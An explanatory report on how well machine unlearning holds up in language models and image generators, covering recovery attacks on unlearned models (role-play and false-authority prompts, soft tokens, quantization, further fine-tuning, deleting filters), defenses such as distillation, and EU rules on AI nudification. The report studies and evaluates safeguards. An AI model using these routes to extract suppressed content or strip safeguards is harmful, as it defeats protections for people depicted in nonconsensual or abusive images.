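Researchers trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights on TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then used six methods to try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Two methods worked through the prompt without changing the weights, and their scores fell sharply as the number of authors grew. The other four were NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, AltPO (which also trains the model on plausible alternative answers) and RMU.

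The standard score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. When only two authors are forgotten, the test uses just 40 questions, so it could easily miss a difference.

For the recovery test, a second language model wrote prompts in eight styles for each of the 40 questions, and rewrote those that failed. The styles included role play, false claims of authority and requests to complete a text. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

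| Method | Forget quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had an almost perfect standard score, yet the attacks recovered three quarters of the answers. The gap between RMU and no unlearning is small enough to be chance. Prompts that simply asked for the full factual answer succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice prompts did worst, at 45% to 70%, which is a problem for a field that relies so much on multiple-choice exams.

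The recovery rates are probably too high, though. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand. The automatic judge had counted seven of them as recoveries, and two of those seven were wrong. In one, the right answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.739. Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by noting that its scores closely follow ROUGE-L, but ROUGE-L would also score this wrong answer too high.

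The study also lacks a recovery rate for a model trained without data on the two authors. Its main example is a prompt that got SimNPO to output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anybody might guess from the name. But other replies repeated long sentences from the invented biographies word for word, which no model could guess. The main finding, that a near-perfect standard score is compatible with a good deal of recovery, is sound, although the exact rates are doubtful.

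Translating the questions into seven other languages recovered only 33 answers in 1,116 attempts. The low count may reflect the scoring method more than the models. The researchers counted words shared with a reference answer, and they describe translating the questions but not the reference answers. A correct reply in Japanese would share almost no words with an English reference.

### From invented authors to real dangers

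Unlearning is easier to test with invented facts than with harmful content. Invented facts appear only in training examples that the researchers can identify exactly, so if the model repeats a made-up biography word for word, the unlearning failed. Harmful content appears in too many documents and forms for anyone to list, and a request for a threatening message has thousands of possible answers.

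The experiment can show that a method or a standard score is unreliable, but its 73% doesn't estimate how often an unlearned chatbot would give information about a poison. The true rate could be lower, because a commercial chatbot is also trained to refuse such questions. It could also be higher, because Llama had learned about the authors in one short round of extra training, whereas a model learns chemistry from a large part of its original data.

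Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found that a model can often infer an unlearned fact from related knowledge it retains, even when its confidence in that knowledge is low. A user may need only to ask about the related knowledge in the right order, as with the school chemistry lessons that add up to a toxic molecule. A test that only rephrases the forbidden question would miss this, so the developer should also ask about the steps that lead to the answer.

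### Answers that the tester put there

Some tests err in the other direction and "recover" content the model didn't contain. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) sensibly proposes that a test should put as little information into the model as possible.

Testers can try to recover unlearned content with soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that a program feeds to the model in place of words and adjusts until the model gives the answer they are looking for. In a model whose tokens each consist of 4,096 16-bit numbers, a single soft token can hold 65,536 bits, or about 8,000 characters of text. Because the program already has the answer, it may be writing that answer into the prompt. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such attacks can draw any information out of a model, so a successful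 attack does not prove that the model remembered something.

A similar doubt applies to TINA+, the attack on image generators that works backward from an existing picture. Running it on a model never trained on nudity would help show how much of the recovered picture comes from the weights.

### Erased pictures that come back

Developers should worry most about unlearned content that returns without an attacker. People who download an image generator often train it further on a few pictures of their own. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can bring back what the developer had erased, an effect they called concept resurgence.

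One study applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 and then trained the edited models on harmless material. One experiment erased 100 celebrities and continued training on pictures of other celebrities. Another erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, and tested the model on I2P prompts that had at least a 70% chance of giving an inappropriate picture. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed the unwanted content for five of the methods on version 1.4.

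| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after more training | Unsafe content, after erasure | Unsafe content, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% | 95% | 55% | 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69% | 32% | 88% |
| SHS | 8% | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| MACE | 4% | 39% | 28% | 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 65% | 67% |

Further harmless training undid most of the erasure for the first three methods. UCE's erasure of celebrities was stable, but it had removed so little unsafe content that not much could return. MACE did best on unsafe content, where its rise of four points is within the margin of error, though more than a quarter of its pictures were already unsafe before the further training.

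After further training, the models sometimes produced erased content that nobody had asked for. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane could produce a car, which had been erased. This happened with four of the seven methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, in at least one test. Suriyakumar and colleagues report it only for everyday objects. If it also happens with pornography, an edited model that a hobbyist trains on pictures of boats could generate pornography for people who asked for boats.

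They also analysed a simplified linear model and proved that unlearned content always partly returns when new training overlaps with it. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1. Its response to a concept is the first weight times the concept's first feature plus the second weight times its second feature. Concept A has the features (1, 0), so the response to it is 1. Unlearning A sets the first weight to 0, which reduces the response to 0.

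The user now trains the model on concept B, with the features (0.6, 0.8). The right response to B is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, but the edited model gives only 0.8. Training makes up the missing 0.6 by moving the weights in the direction of B's features:

change = 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)

The first weight is now 0.36, so more than a third of the response to A has returned, although no training example showed A. The weight would have stayed at zero only if B's features had been at right angles to A's. Pictures of different celebrities probably overlap considerably, which may be why the celebrity figures are so bad. Likewise, training an edited model on swimwear should be riskier than training it on horses.

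These models date from 2022, and all seven methods are now old. In a later paper, *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou describe the same weakness in language models. They write that unlearning methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text are vulnerable to further training on unrelated, safe data. In *No Safe Dose*, such training made image generators less safe even when they had not undergone unlearning, so part of the rise in the table may not come from the return of unlearned content. To separate the two effects, a developer should give the original model the same extra training and compare the results.

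### Rounding the edit away

Unlearned content can return even if the user never trains the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that unlearning can be undone by quantization, which changes a model's weights by storing them in fewer bits. Quantization lets a user run a larger model on an ordinary computer. For example, a language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

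One study tested two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. When the methods also protected the model's other abilities, the unlearned models retained an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were converted to 4 bits. In the worst example reported, retained knowledge of the Harry Potter books rose from 13% to 89%.

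The arithmetic explains why. Quantization to N bits rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. At 4 bits, the step is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3, which erases the edit. At 8 bits, the step is 0.00625, and the two values remain distinct, at about 0.319 and 0.338.

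Unlearning usually makes such small changes because large ones damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that one common test of unlearning uses a training step of at most 0.00001, while Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with steps up to 30 times as large. They propose taking larger steps, but only in the parts of the network that matter most for the forgotten text. This helped the edit survive rounding, but it also made the result very sensitive to the choice of settings, so a developer could easily end up with a worse model.

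The finding seems to hold more widely. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* repeated the experiment with a different test and family of models, and the suppressed knowledge came back. It also came back after pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. This was the author's first research project, and I2P-style tests on compressed image generators would be more relevant to pornography. However, the explanation based on rounding doesn't depend on the kind of model.

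This is one of the easiest problems to test for. Converting a model takes no training, so a developer can run the same forget prompts on the 8-bit and 4-bit versions before publishing any version. A company that hosts its own model should test the version it serves, which may well be compressed.

### Training against difficult prompts

One way to make unlearning sturdier is to look for the prompts that defeat it and train on those. The program alternates between two steps. First it searches for changes to a forget prompt that bring the unwanted content back, and then it adjusts the weights to stop the worst of them. In other words, it minimises

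(highest probability of unwanted output among the altered prompts) + λ · (change in behaviour on the retain set)

If three wordings produce unwanted output 1%, 2% and 60% of the time, the average is 21%. Ordinary training would target all three wordings to lower that average, whereas this training concentrates on the third.

Searching for attacks during training adds a lot of computation. If each search takes ten steps, every training step requires about eleven times as much computation as before. Farashah and colleagues write that earlier methods that trained text encoders this way also made ordinary pictures worse, which is why their own method, TEA, avoids searching for attacks. A model trained this way is also trained only on the kinds of change that the search can find. It may resist unusual wordings, but the unlearned content may still return when somebody trains the model on pictures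 of boats.

### Leaving common features alone

Making unlearning resist later training needs a different approach. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) observes that most unlearning damages features the model uses for all sorts of text. Its method identifies these shared features and removes them from the calculation before updating the weights. If a hazardous sentence produces the activation (3, 4), and the first number measures a feature shared with ordinary text, the update uses only (0, 4).

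This protects the model's general ability and plausibly makes the edit last longer. Further training on ordinary text will quickly repair a damaged feature that such text also uses, as in the example with two weights, but is unlikely to repair one that only the hazardous text used.

After an attempt to recover the unlearned content from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the method had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as circuit breaking on hazardous biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. Circuit breaking was the best of the older methods tested. Such ratios can be huge if the older method achieved almost nothing. If circuit breaking lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, for example, 80 times as much would be 16 points. The side effects were small, with prediction error on Wikipedia text rising by only 0.1%. The method took under 3 seconds per fact on one chip, so a thousand facts would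 take less than an hour. But the developer has to supply the facts, which is easier for virology than for harassment.

### Distilling into a fresh model

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) goes further and discards the old weights. The developer first applies any standard unlearning method, then trains a student model with random initial weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. Even if the first model only hides the content, the student has little chance to learn it, because it doesn't appear in those outputs.

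The student resisted relearning much better than the teacher did. The price is the training of a whole new model, which is what unlearning was supposed to avoid. A cheaper version, UNDO, keeps part of the old weights:

1. Unlearn the content as before.
2. Damage a copy of the unlearned model by adding random noise to its weights.
3. Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone once through the original training data.

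More noise destroys more of the hidden content, but the damage takes longer to repair, so the developer can choose how much repair time to accept in exchange for resistance. Experiments have tested this on unlearning a language and unlearning arithmetic, which are much more clearly defined targets than hateful speech. Resistance rose roughly in proportion to the noise in the language experiment, while a little noise already helped a good deal in the arithmetic one.

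The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher still produces pornography for "sunbather wearing nothing", the student will learn to do so too, and in the student the ability will be as well established as any other. A developer should therefore test the teacher with difficult wordings before distillation, because a fault found afterwards means repeating the distillation.

The most thorough distillation takes about as much compute as training a model on filtered data, the method that gave O'Brien and colleagues' models strong resistance to relearning. Unlike filtering, distillation doesn't require finding the harmful documents in the training data, only a teacher model that behaves well. It may therefore be more realistic for material as diffuse as harassment, which nobody can reliably pick out of a web collection.

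## Legal duties and the decision to release

No test can prove that unlearned content will never come back, so developers have to decide how much evidence is enough to release an edited model. The European Union sets a legal standard for two kinds of output. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems' makers have taken adequate precautions.

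### What the EU bans cover

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They appear in Article 5, which lists forbidden practices. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 directive, regardless of consent.

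Lawmakers limited point (ba) to depictions of the genitals, pubic area, anus, bare buttocks or bare female breasts, and to depictions of sexually explicit activity even when these parts are covered. Pornography of imaginary adults falls outside it, as do realistic pictures that show neither these body parts nor sexually explicit activity. A program may also brighten an existing nude photograph, or produce a simulated mammogram with the patient's consent. A developer could include these permitted cases in a retain set as examples that closely resemble prohibited ones.

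Most of Grok's bikini pictures would probably have fallen outside point (ba), because Grok usually refused nudity and changed people's clothes instead. Point (ba) could still have covered a bikini picture that showed the person in sexually explicit activity. Point (bb) might also miss some of the 23,000 images that appeared to show children, because the 2011 directive focuses on sexual conduct and sexual organs, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted swimwear.

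A picture violates point (ba) only if it shows a real person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without consent, and a model cannot determine consent. Erasing both nudity and sexually explicit activity is the simplest way to comply, though it goes further than the law requires. If a model takes only text, a developer could instead erase the names of real people and keep the ability to generate nudes of imaginary people. This would be fragile in a model with open weights, since harmless further training brought back most of the celebrities that ESD had erased. It would also not protect private individuals, because a user can add them to the model with a small file trained on their photographs.

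Speech models raise a similar problem. After Kong and Chaudhuri's redaction, one of five voices was still recognisable in 40% of clips, which would be far too many if the clips were fake sexual recordings of a real man.

### The test for general-purpose products

The bans apply differently to providers, who put a system on the market, and deployers, who use one. A provider breaks them if its system is intended to make the forbidden material, as a "nudifier" site is. A provider with other intentions breaks them only if all of the following are true:

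1. The system's design, training, capabilities or interface make the material a foreseeable and reproducible result.
2. Getting that result takes no "significant technical modification".
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that somebody has observed or reported.

A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system in order to make such material, so an accidental output doesn't break them. The AI Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people acting privately. Someone at home who uses AI to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph may still be committing a crime under other laws.

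The word "reproducible" is hard to apply to a model that draws its outputs at random. If a prompt yields a forbidden picture 2% of the time, somebody who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. A cautious developer should treat such a picture as reproducible, because running a prompt 100 times takes no skill.

The EU regulation sets no maximum failure rate either. Its recitals, or explanatory notes, describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, even under foreseeable attempts to get around them. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the material still appears, and testing only with prompts that don't try to evade the safeguards won't be enough. Stronger evidence would be the rate under published attacks, with its upper limit, for both the complete product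 and the model with each safeguard switched off.

### Does unlearning count as a safeguard?

The recitals' examples of suitable measures include data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, detection of abuse and a way to report bad content. Unlearning is not on the list, but the list is introduced with "could include", so a developer may rely on unlearning if the results are good enough.

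The recitals also state that the bans should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to make such material. Compliance therefore depends on what the system outputs, and suppression can be enough. The objection that suppression leaves information in the weights matters here only if users can extract that information.

The main obstacle is reliability. In Farashah and colleagues' tests, prompts designed to produce nudity still succeeded about a third of the time after ESD and more than 40% of the time after UCE. A company that relied on either method alone would struggle to call its safeguards adequate when a filter could have caught many of the remaining pictures. Before these bans existed, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) argued in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that the AI Act could give unlearning important new uses, but only if researchers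 closed sizable gaps between what the methods do and what the law requires. The results for ESD and UCE suggest that the argument still holds.

Developers have more experience with the measures on the list, such as the data cleaning and output filter that OpenAI used for DALL·E 3, than with unlearning. The sensible legal strategy for a hosted product is to start with such measures and add unlearning if it measurably lowers the number of forbidden pictures that get through.

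The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The new guidelines will add to general ones from 2025, under which providers were already expected to prevent foreseeable misuse. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to be used for a prohibited purpose, and their terms of use should exclude such purposes. The Commission says the 2025 guidelines are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on interpretation.

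### How much modification is significant?

For open-weight models, the provider's responsibility depends largely on the meaning of "significant technical modification", which Article 5 does not define. If a safeguard can be removed without significant modification, the provider is responsible for what the model does without it. Earlier experiments give some idea of how much work it takes to remove a safeguard.

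| What the user does | What can return | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a filter or steering step | Everything it blocked | A few lines of code |
| Restores the original text encoder | Everything the edit to the encoder redirected | Replacing one file |
| Stores the weights in 4 bits | In tests on text models, most of the forgotten knowledge | A routine conversion, no training |
| Trains the model on harmless pictures | In one test of ESD, most of the erased celebrities | A hobbyist's usual training run |
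| Trains the model on the unwanted material | Almost anything, given enough examples | Collecting examples, then training |

The first two changes hardly seem significant, since people with little technical knowledge can follow instructions for both. The third is a standard way to fit a model onto a home computer. The fourth is harder to classify because it changes the weights a good deal, but the user may not know that it also changes what the model will draw. Only the last looks clearly significant, and even that is doubtful if someone has already posted a file that makes the change.

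This is the best legal argument for unlearning. A filter shipped alongside open weights fails at the first change in the table, while an edit to the image-making network may survive the first two and perhaps the third. Data cleaning has the same advantage and probably lasts longer, but it requires retraining a model that already exists. A developer who chooses unlearning should repeat the tests after each of the first four changes, and should not treat an edit to the text encoder as a safeguard for open weights.

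It is also unclear whether the bans cover someone who publishes only weights, because they apply to AI systems and the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system. But lawmakers mentioned open-source releases when they described how providers should correct misuse, so they seem to have expected the bans to cover at least some of these releases. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) asked in October for the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they did not consider the matter settled.

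### Fines and the first day of enforcement

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. For most companies the maximum fine is

the larger of €35 million and 7% of worldwide annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million. But for small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the smaller of the two amounts (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudifier site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000, which its owner might accept as a business expense. Shultz and colleagues found that most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU, where even a small fine may be difficult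 to collect.

Their audit also shows a limit to what rules about AI systems can achieve. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six women members. The count includes removed pages and search results with no picture behind them. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 members had pages that contained no AI system but helped people find one, by placing a link to a nudifier beside the member's portrait or biography.

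Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the bans began. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be a box where users confirm that they have consent. When the investigators uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person, none of the sites rejected it for its content, and six showed a nude version for free.

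The first morning is too early to judge enforcement, and the upload test does not prove a violation. The investigators used a picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid undressing anybody real. Such a person is not identifiable, so undressing the picture falls outside point (ba). The investigators suggest that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legal way to test the sites with pictures that volunteers have donated.

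At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The sites' operators are clearly responsible for what they sell. Alibaba could have made their work harder by making the model unlearn nudity before publishing the weights, but a business with paying customers can afford to train it back in. Unlearning probably does more to stop a curious teenager with a downloaded model than a company that makes its money from nudification.

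### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok under consumer protection law. The defendants include SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI, the new name of xAI. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia accuses them of deliberately removing standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product.

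Much of Virginia's evidence concerns instructions and marketing, not training data. The state cites Grok's system prompt, the instructions the company gives the model before the user types anything. In it, the company told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Virginia also alleges that X misled the public in January about its limits on editing photographs, because people could still make such images in the separate app and on the website.

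SpaceXSI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither such content nor nonconsensual explicit images of real people belonged on X or Grok. It said that it acts against accounts, notifies the police and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims, and the company did not explain in its response why rival chatbots refused requests that Grok accepted.

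Unlearning would give a company little protection against a lawsuit of this kind if its instructions and advertising encouraged the harmful outputs. It could even add a legal risk if the company overstated the result. Virginia alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law, which would total $25 million if a court counted 10,000 violations. A company that announces it has "removed" nudity from a model, when it has only made nudity rarer, could face a similar complaint. It would be safer to publish how often the model still produces nudity and how this was tested.

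### Testing without breaking the law

Somebody has to try to defeat a safeguard to show that it works. For adult nudity, a developer can test with photographs of consenting volunteers. If the product edits photographs of real people, this is a better test than using invented faces.

Child sexual abuse material is much harder to test for. Point (bb) has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a legitimate reason to handle such material. The exception includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, if it is done to check compliance with the ban, according to the recitals. Because the exception depends on each country's criminal law, a test allowed in one member state may be illegal in another. A company that also works in the United States, where even attempting to generate this material is illegal, would do better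 to leave such tests to authorised bodies.

### Correcting a model after release

The duty to correct reported misuse is easiest to meet when the provider runs the model on its own computers. The provider can then block a new wording the same day, suspend an account, edit the weights for everyone at once, or withdraw the product. It also sees what people ask for, so it can write forget prompts based on new kinds of abuse. The recitals suggest that providers with this much control could track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

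A provider that has published its weights can release a corrected version, warn users, and ask the sites that distribute the old version to take it down, but it cannot change the copies people already have. European Union lawmakers partly allowed for this by asking only for corrections that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system. That allowance covers only corrections, so the provider still needs adequate safeguards at release.

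When a developer corrects a public open-weight model by unlearning and releases the new version, somebody can also use the difference between the two versions to make the old one worse, as with Ilharco and colleagues' toxic task vector. The developer can avoid this by unlearning the content before the first release and never publishing the unedited weights.

Removing a picture from the internet is a separate duty. Shultz and colleagues note that new American and British rules require nonconsensual intimate AI images to be removed within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. Taking down a picture helps the person in it, but the model that made it can produce another within seconds.

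### Many requests, one after another

Reports of misuse keep coming after release, and each new edit can disturb the earlier ones. The model with two weights from the analysis of returning concepts shows how. Unlearning concept A, with features (1, 0), left the weights at (0, 1). Suppose a second report requires the developer to unlearn concept B, with features (0.6, 0.8). The response to B is now 0.8, and the smallest change that brings it to zero is

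−0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.48, −0.64)

The new weights are (−0.48, 0.36). The response to B is zero, as intended, but the response to A has changed from 0 to −0.48, so the first edit no longer holds. The only weights that give zero for both concepts are (0, 0), which would leave the model unable to respond to anything. A large network has many more weights to adjust, but the same conflict arises whenever concepts share features.

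A developer should therefore keep every earlier forget set and handle all the requests together. This is easy with UCE because its formula accepts a list of phrases of any length. The developer can add the new phrase and recalculate the edit from the original weights in seconds, instead of editing the already edited model. Methods that need training can also start again from the original with the longer list, but this takes more compute. Both approaches require the developer to store the unedited model securely, which is fine for suppression but could defeat the purpose if somebody has a legal right to have their data removed.

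The developer also has to keep the tests from earlier reports and rerun them before every update. After 20 reports, with 300 test pictures for each, that would mean generating 6,000 pictures, plus the near misses. This takes little computing time compared with training, and it would show whether the latest edit had undone an earlier one.

Many reports should lead to a correction that covers everyone, rather than to separate unlearning requests. If a woman complains that a chatbot edited her photograph to remove her clothes, her report is evidence of a general fault in how the model edits photographs.

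### Hosting first

A developer who plans an open release has good reason to run the model as a hosted service first, while it can still correct the model, because it can't correct the weights once they are published. For the text-to-image model that should not make pornography, a few months of real requests would probably uncover faults like "japanese body" that nobody thought to put in the forget set. The developer could unlearn those before publishing the weights.

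Offering the model as a hosted service first won't show what happens when people change the weights, so the developer still has to test such changes privately. If the model produces nudity again after someone swaps a file, converts the weights to 4 bits or trains it on unrelated images such as pictures of boats, the developer should keep it hosted until a better edit, or a new model trained on cleaner data, passes the same tests.
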